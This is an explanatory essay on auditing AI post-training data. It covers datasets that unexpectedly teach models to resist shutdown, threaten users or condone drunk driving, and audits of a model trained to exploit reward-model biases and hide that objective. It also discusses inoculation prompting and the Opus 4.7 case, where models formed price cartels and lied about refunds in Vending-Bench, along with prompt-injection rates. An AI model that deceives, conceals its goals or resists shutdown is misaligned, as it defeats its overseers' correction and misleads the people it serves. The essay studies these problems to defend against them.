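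Suppose reviewers approve every example in a training set. The argument that their approval can't certify the set has four steps:

1. What a model learns depends on the sum of the changes that all the examples cause, so it depends on which examples the set contains and in what proportions.
2. Two sets can consist entirely of acceptable examples and still teach different things. Tülu 3's corrections of false inventions, with and without added examples that accept true ones, are such a pair.
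3. Per-example review gives the same result for both sets, because every example in both passes.
4. The result therefore can't show which of the two lessons a model will learn. If one of them is unacceptable, passing the review doesn't certify the set.

The second step doesn't hold for every possible review. If reviewers were so strict that any combination of the examples they approved would be safe, their approval would show that the whole training set was safe. But they would have to reject every example that could contribute to a harmful combination, which would leave very little useful data.

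Per-example review can certify some facts about the data, such as that no example contains a certain phone number. The argument concerns only what passing review guarantees about the trained model, and it doesn't show that review often fails in practice.

Audits of the whole set face a weaker version of the same problem. A model can learn different things from two sets that have identical word counts or identical clusters. Each additional measurement distinguishes more of these pairs, but certifying a set would require measurements that determine everything a particular model will learn from it.

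### Predicting side effects from the data

Ye and colleagues also used their datasets with surprising side effects to test how well people and models can predict what a dataset will teach. The full collection has 6,575 datasets, most with 150 examples. They made the datasets with automated methods that wrote, rewrote or selected ordinary-looking examples, and kept the datasets that made a small model show one of eight target behaviours more often. These behaviours include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, condoning drunk driving and adopting the nineteenth-century persona.

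One of the datasets opens with chatty answers about leftover chicken, taco seasoning and how to explain addition to a child. After training on it, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home". Three language models had read the whole dataset, and none had picked drunk driving when choosing from the list of eight behaviours.

For the human study, the team recruited 25 machine learning researchers, mostly PhD students, and chose 64 datasets, eight for each behaviour. Each participant judged eight of these and, as an attention check, an extra dataset that openly showed a behaviour. Four people failed the check, which left 21 participants and 168 predictions.

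The participants saw ten random examples from each dataset. They could also open all 150, search them and take notes. They then picked the behaviour they thought the dataset would cause from the list of eight. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and looked beyond the first ten examples 35% of the time.

After the study, Ye and colleagues discovered that each of the 64 datasets caused at least one behaviour besides its target. They therefore counted an answer as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset caused, which raised the score for random guessing from 12.5% to about 50%. The table shows results under both scoring methods. The model is GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at length.

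| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did slightly better than chance on both measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the researchers. The target-only scores are the better evidence of its advantage. On the more generous measure, someone who always answered that the small model would resist shutdown, without reading anything, would have scored at least 67%, because at least 43 of the 64 datasets had that effect. Most of the extra credit GPT-5.6 Sol received on that measure came from this answer. The comparison also favours GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat because it read all 150 examples every time.

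Larger models weren't reliably better. In a separate test on the same 64 datasets, the most expensive of three versions of GPT-5.6, presumably the largest, succeeded 86% of the time at naming a behaviour the dataset caused, while a cheaper version succeeded 88% of the time. Across the full collection, the most expensive version was the most accurate on some kinds of dataset but not on others. All three versions missed the target behaviour for 20% of the collection.

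A real auditor has no list of eight behaviours to choose from. When Claude Opus 4.8 read each full dataset and gave up to four guesses of its own, a guess clearly matched the target for 19% of the datasets, and the best guess partially matched it for another 37%.

### What the study can't measure

Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with surprising effects, so the size of their collection doesn't show how common such datasets are. For one of their four methods, they trained the small model on about 190,000 candidate datasets. For the human study, they chose a mix of datasets that language models found easy and ones they found hard, so the 63% isn't an average for the collection or for ordinary training data.

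Training on random samples of ordinary data, from Tülu 3, also changed some behaviours enough to pass the original threshold, so the researchers set a stricter one for a follow-up collection. When they retrained the small model on 540 datasets from that collection, 66% again produced their target behaviour at the stricter threshold. Some apparent side effects may have little to do with the particular examples. For instance, Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the model more willing to engage with questions about being shut down, which it had often answered with disclaimers.

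The multiple-choice test also couldn't measure false alarms, because every dataset had an effect and "none" was not an option. Suppose one dataset in 100 has a harmful side effect, and an auditor flags 86% of the harmful datasets and 10% of the others. Only about 8% of the auditor's warnings would be right. The warnings could still be useful if a developer could check each one with a short trial run, but the developer would need to know the false alarm rate to decide whether the checks were worthwhile.

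### A blind search for a hidden objective

Another kind of test starts with a trained model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

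*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in detail. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with film recommendations. In the replication, DPO then trained it to give responses that exploited these biases. The researchers left five of the biases out of the preference pairs, yet DPO also made the model exploit those five more often. Someone who reviewed only the preference pairs would have had no reason to expect this, and the documents on their own could pass for articles about AI research.

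The best evidence on what access to training data adds comes from AI agents that attempted the same audit. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes agents that could chat with the model, examine its internal features and search its training data by meaning. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the data and examining the model's internal features were key to success.

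Searching the data probably helped because the documents describe the biases in plain language. An agent that has a lead about reward models can search for that term and find the explanation. Searching number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls would turn up nothing about owls. Anthropic also developed its agents on the audit it used to test them, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

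Questioning a model without access to its training data can fail almost completely. In the original audit, one technique had the model continue a passage about an assistant's strange behaviour, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases. After Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained their copy of the model to resist questioning, this technique and a similar one revealed almost nothing.

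How a behaviour got into a model also affects whether an auditor can find it. *AuditBench* has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent that could only chat with a model and then make ten guesses succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58% by having another model write varied passages for the target to continue. Most of the improvement came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. Models trained on demonstrations were harder to audit, which is discouraging because post-training data consists mostly of demonstrations.

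Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A tool's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add to an audit.

### Why the right check depends on the route

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some planted effects survived every data-level defence they tested.

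*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* partly explains when an audit can work. In its experiments, students learn to match a teacher's output probabilities, with any direct sign of the trait left out. Which check works depends on which part of the network carries the trait to the student.

In small image networks, a check run before training predicted almost perfectly whether a student network would acquire its teacher's ability to recognize digits (AUC 0.997). The student started with the same parameters as the teacher and learned to recognize digits by matching the teacher's outputs on random noise, though those outputs were unrelated to digits. The check measures the angle between the student's first parameter update and the direction in which training had moved the teacher's parameters.

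The same check is unreliable for a language model's preference for a single word. That preference passes through the overlap between tokens' output vectors, which can be similar in models with different starting parameters. A student built from a different base model acquired the preference just as fully, although its score on the check was a quarter as high. An auditor who took a low score to mean "safe" would have been wrong in all eight conditions tested.

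Removing the word itself didn't prevent transfer either. In one experiment, the student never trained on a brand's name, but its probability of producing the name rose to 0.40, averaged over ten brands. This preference was easy to find after training by looking for tokens that had become unusually probable.

Neither kind of check was good enough for sycophancy. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with false claims even though the researcher left words of agreement and correction out of the training. A scan of the trained student detected a change, but no single token represented the behaviour, and editing the tokens the scan flagged had no effect.

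A check is reliable only if it measures something that the transfer depends on. Otherwise a clean result may mean only that the auditor used the wrong check, and the paper gives no way to predict which route an unknown trait will take. The failures on sycophancy don't rule out a check that works. The results also may not carry over exactly to ordinary training sets, because the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which contain more information than text alone.

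### The case for auditing anyway

Most of the known failures in real training sets had simple causes that people could see once they looked, such as the similar prompts behind Tülu 3's denial of true inventions or the Dolci pairs that rewarded compliance with harmful requests. An audit that caught only patterns like these would have prevented many of the failures, even though it could not certify a training set as free of problems.

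The tools are also improving, though unevenly. Language models already predict side effects better than researchers do, and the analysis of Dolci found at least one effect that nobody would have thought to test for. SALVE did well on number lists, but MDF badly underestimated the effect of the Reagan data.

Known failures probably make auditing look easier than it is. Failures with simple causes are the easiest to trace, and in most known cases someone had noticed the model misbehaving before anyone searched the data. Ye and colleagues cite a less obvious case, a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset made the model more dishonest, even though it looked like ordinary post-training data. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the post-training of Opus 4.8.

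## What this means for curating alignment data

Alignment data is the part of a post-training set that developers include to make a model refuse harmful requests, answer truthfully, describe itself accurately and keep a consistent character. Murray and colleagues often traced failures to "imbalanced or underspecified chunks" of training data, and chunks of alignment data are especially likely to be both.

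Alignment datasets are often small, like the 240 prompts about the model's identity in Tülu 3's training data. The behaviours they teach are also hard to specify fully. Refusing a request or correcting a user is right only in some situations, so the data also needs examples of when not to do it. A model that solves maths problems needs few examples of when not to solve one.

Narrow phrasing makes this worse. Suppose a set of 100,000 examples contains 2,000 refusals, and the person who wrote the refused prompts began 600 of them with "How would someone". If 1% of the other 98,000 prompts begin the same way, 38% of all prompts with this opening get a refusal, compared with 2% of prompts overall. The lift is 19, although these 600 refusals make up only 0.6% of the set.

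Alignment behaviours also conflict with one another. One chunk of the data shows the model refusing, while another shows it helping with requests that only sound dangerous, so any difference in style between the two can become a cue for whether to refuse.

Language models generate much alignment data, partly because people have written little text in the voice of an AI assistant. Character data is probably the most exposed to the generating model's habits, because every sentence of a response can express character, including that model's traits.

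### The Claude Opus 4.7 case

Training that isn't about honesty can also affect it. Claude Opus 4.7 was trained on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so Anthropic left it out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't publish the examples, so outsiders can't tell whether some of them were individually bad or whether the problem was visible only in aggregate.

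The models differed clearly in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation run by Andon Labs in which a model manages a vending machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models had used practices such as forming price cartels and lying about refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices sometimes, but Andon Labs found no deception.

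Opus 4.8 was also worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. Anthropic attributes both weaknesses to the missing training. Other problems, such as leaving the machine mostly empty, may have another cause. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

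Opus 4.8 is also less resistant to most prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The table shows how often a single attack succeeded when the models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards.

| Setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Using a computer | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Using a web browser | 40.0% | 31.5% |

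Testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, so that comparison favours Opus 4.8.

Anthropic doesn't connect these results to the missing training, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects that removing it caused them, because a model that hasn't practised against adversarial agents is easier to fool. This is plausible but unproven. Opus 4.8 also mistakes harmless content for an attack less often, so some of the lost resistance may have come from reducing false alarms.

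Mowshowitz argues that keeping a model naive can't be a lasting solution, because it must understand deception without practising it. DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* credits the removal with at least part of the model's improved honesty, and asks which other skills also make a model less honest.

The problem seems hard to avoid, judging by later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. It is unclear whether Anthropic had brought back the business training for either model.

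### Choosing a remedy

Removing the business training also removed some of Opus 4.8's useful skills, because the same data taught both the skills and the dishonesty. The best fix for a flaw depends on how easily a developer can separate the unwanted lesson from the wanted one.

| Remedy | Fits when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove examples | A small, identifiable group of examples teaches the flaw | The model loses whatever else they taught |
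| Add contrast cases | A topic or name has become a cue | Too many can reverse the cue |
| Vary the phrasing | Wording or layout has become a cue | A model that rewrites the prompts may add its own habits |
| Rebalance chunks | The model shows a behaviour too often or too rarely everywhere | Cues stay in place |
| Explain the trait away | A known trait runs through many useful examples | Related traits change too, or the trait returns in some contexts |

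The invented set with 2,000 refusals shows why the choice matters. Suppose the developer rebalances it by deleting a random half of the refusals. Refusals fall from 38% to 23% of responses to "How would someone" prompts and from 2% to 1% of all responses, so the lift rises from 19 to 23. The model may refuse less overall, but the opening is as strong a cue as before.

Rewriting 580 of the 600 openings would remove the cue, because the opening would then appear in 1% of refusals, the same rate as in the rest of the set. The new openings would have to be common in ordinary prompts too, or they would become cues themselves.

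Removing the cue with contrast cases alone would take about 40,600 helpful responses to prompts with that opening. Contrast cases make more sense for a cue that nobody can reword, such as the name of the iPhone 13. They can also work without making the cue useless, as long as they make the real reason for refusing a better predictor of refusal than the cue. This may be why adding some true cases was enough to reduce Tülu 3's denial of true inventions.

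### Explaining a trait away

Some traits appear in so many useful examples that a developer can't delete or reword all of those examples. Bhalla and colleagues group several existing methods under the name "explaining away". With these methods, the developer supplies another explanation for the trait during training, to make the model less likely to adopt it as a general habit.

For DPO, they add a term to the loss:

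loss = −log σ(*β*Δ + *λA*)

Here *β*Δ is the quantity inside σ in the ordinary DPO loss, *A* measures how much more of the trait the chosen response has than the rejected one, and *λ* sets the strength of the correction.

In the earlier example, the long answer won in 60 of 100 pairs, and the loss was lowest at a margin of *m* ≈ 0.41 in favour of long answers. If *λA* is 0.41 when the chosen answer is the long one and −0.41 when it is the short one, the loss is lowest at *m* = 0, so training no longer pushes the model towards long answers. Doubling *λ* moves the minimum to *m* = −0.41, and the model learns to prefer short answers.

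A developer can supply the explanation in three ways:

- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait, such as a projection onto a persona vector, from the reward.
- Steering adds the trait's direction to the model's internal activity during training and stops adding it afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the trait, such as a request to write very formally, and removes it after training.

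Bhalla and colleagues tested these methods on the traits they had planted in 5% of the Dolci data, such as overconfidence and talk of goblins. In the planted preference pairs, only the chosen response showed the trait. All three methods generally reduced the traits substantially compared with ordinary DPO on the same data, though the amount varied.

A filter that dropped individual words from training worked less well on diffuse traits. Dropping a few words could remove most of the goblins, but overconfidence runs through a whole answer and remains after the most confident words are dropped. The researchers didn't test a filter that removes whole examples because they knew which examples they had planted, and removing those would have amounted to ordinary training.

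The ranking of the methods changed for flaws that Dolci already had. For excess formatting, the word filter was among the best methods, presumably because bold text and emojis take up short stretches of a response. Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too.

Reward shaping worked best for refusals, and was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it from that experiment. Habits limited to one kind of prompt were harder to remove. Even the best method didn't reduce praise in physics answers or the strange fan fiction by a statistically significant amount, though it did for invented links.

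### The limits of inoculation

Inoculation prompting is simple to try because it changes only the prompts. To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained a model on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The model was then rarely misaligned under ordinary prompts. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate 2025 paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions work better if they bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training. A developer can therefore compare many candidate instructions without training anything.

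An instruction to misbehave is less useful if the model refuses it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that several instructions often failed to produce the intended bad advice. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

An inoculated model has still learned the trait, and instructions similar to the one used in training can bring it back. Tan and colleagues' model became misaligned again when told "You are evil", and to some degree when told that it writes insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues took training data that makes models identify as Hitler and added an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might. None of the inoculated models identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so 90% of the time when that instruction was restored.

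Using an invented word in the instruction doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the model's misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.43 when the prompt mentioned a simulation instead of the invented word.

A developer who uses inoculation should therefore test the model with prompts that resemble the instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings the behaviour back more strongly if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one the instruction produced. Similarity between these states predicts the effect better than similarity in wording, so it could help developers choose which prompts to test. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) studies an additional training stage in which the model sees the instruction again but learns to respond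 as if the instruction were absent.

### An audit plan for 100,000 examples

Suppose a team has 100,000 SFT examples in 20 chunks, averaging 1,000 tokens per example. It wants to train a large model that also has an 8-billion-parameter version. The following plan should take one person about a week and cost about $2,000 in computing, though these are rough estimates and nobody has tested the plan as a whole.

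1. **Label origins (one day).** Record each example's source, its purpose, the filters it passed, and the person or model that wrote it. If a model wrote it, keep the system prompt. For each chunk, write down what it should teach and where that behaviour should stop.

2. **Count features by chunk (one day).** Make a table with a row for each chunk and a column for each of about 500 features, such as opening phrases, headings, refusals, praise and links. Each of the 10,000 cells holds a count and a lift. Make a second table that compares features of the prompts with features of the responses across the whole set. Use the Benjamini–Hochberg method to discard likely flukes, then rank the rest by lift. The calculation takes minutes, and reading the results takes most of the day.

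3. **Describe and cluster (one day and about $1,800).** Have a language model describe each prompt and each response separately, then cluster the descriptions and calculate lifts between clusters. This takes 200,000 calls. If each call uses 800 tokens of input and 200 of output, the total at the Opus 4.8 prices listed in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* ($5 and $25 per million tokens) is $1,800. A smaller model would cost less.

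4. **Check through the model (half a day).** Use persona vectors to measure the traits that matter most, and average the results separately for each chunk and each cluster of prompts. At the speed that Kowal and colleagues measured, this takes about four hours, though a large model would need longer. For preference data, use SAE tests instead. Bhalla and colleagues' default settings ignore any group with fewer than 25 pairs.

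5. **Run small trials (one day and about $60).** Train the 8-billion-parameter version on the whole set. A random tenth of the set would contain only about 24 examples from a chunk of 240. One pass takes about 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 3.3 hours on a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Three runs with the original data and three with the corrected data take 20 hours, which costs $60 at $3 an hour. Test each suspected habit with 1,000 prompts. A rise from 2% to 6% would then be more than four standard errors.

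6. **Audit the final mix again (half a day).** Filtering, rewriting and merging can all create new cues, so repeat the counts after the last change. Only new or rewritten examples need new descriptions.

The team should set a stopping rule before it starts. For example, it could allow the trained model to refuse at most three percentage points more harmless requests than before. The team then works through the highest-ranked findings and reads 60 of the rest, drawn at random. If none of the 60 calls for a change and the trial runs stay within the limits, the audit can stop. By the same reasoning as for reading random examples, probably fewer than 3/60, or 5%, of the unread findings would call for a change. If any of the 60 calls for a change, the team reads the next batch and draws again.

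This rule covers only patterns that the audit flagged. To estimate how many patterns the audit misses, a colleague could plant ten patterns of 50 examples each before it starts and delete them afterwards. If the auditor finds only six, the team should expect to miss real patterns of similar size. Even a good score would not guarantee that the audit found every real pattern, since GPT-5.6 Sol often missed the target behaviour in Ye and colleagues' test.

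### What disclosure rules can reveal

Outsiders can't carry out such an audit without the data, and current disclosure rules don't require developers to release it. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the two main laws. California's Training Data Transparency Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they include synthetic data. The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

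Companies have complied with vague disclosures. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. The AI company xAI challenged the California law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

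An outsider can learn from a summary of this kind that a developer used text written by models, which is a reason to look for inherited habits. If the summary gave the size of each part, it could also show that a topic takes up a large share of the set. But it can't show which features occur together. A list of Tülu 3's 19 parts and their sizes would not reveal that "elucidate" is a cue for code or that LaTeX is a cue for sympy. Murray and colleagues could find those links because Ai2 had released the training examples.

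Developers could disclose more without releasing every example. They could publish the purpose and size of each chunk, the model and instructions that produced it, the strongest correlations in the final mix, and the side effects they found in audits. Orr also wants companies to explain why they chose their data, because a list of contents gives outsiders little basis for contesting those choices.

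Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.8 contains both kinds of disclosure. Its description of the training data lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A similar list for Opus 4.7 would not have revealed the problem with that model's business training. Anthropic disclosed that problem almost 100 pages further into the Opus 4.8 card, in a short passage about a simulated vending machine.
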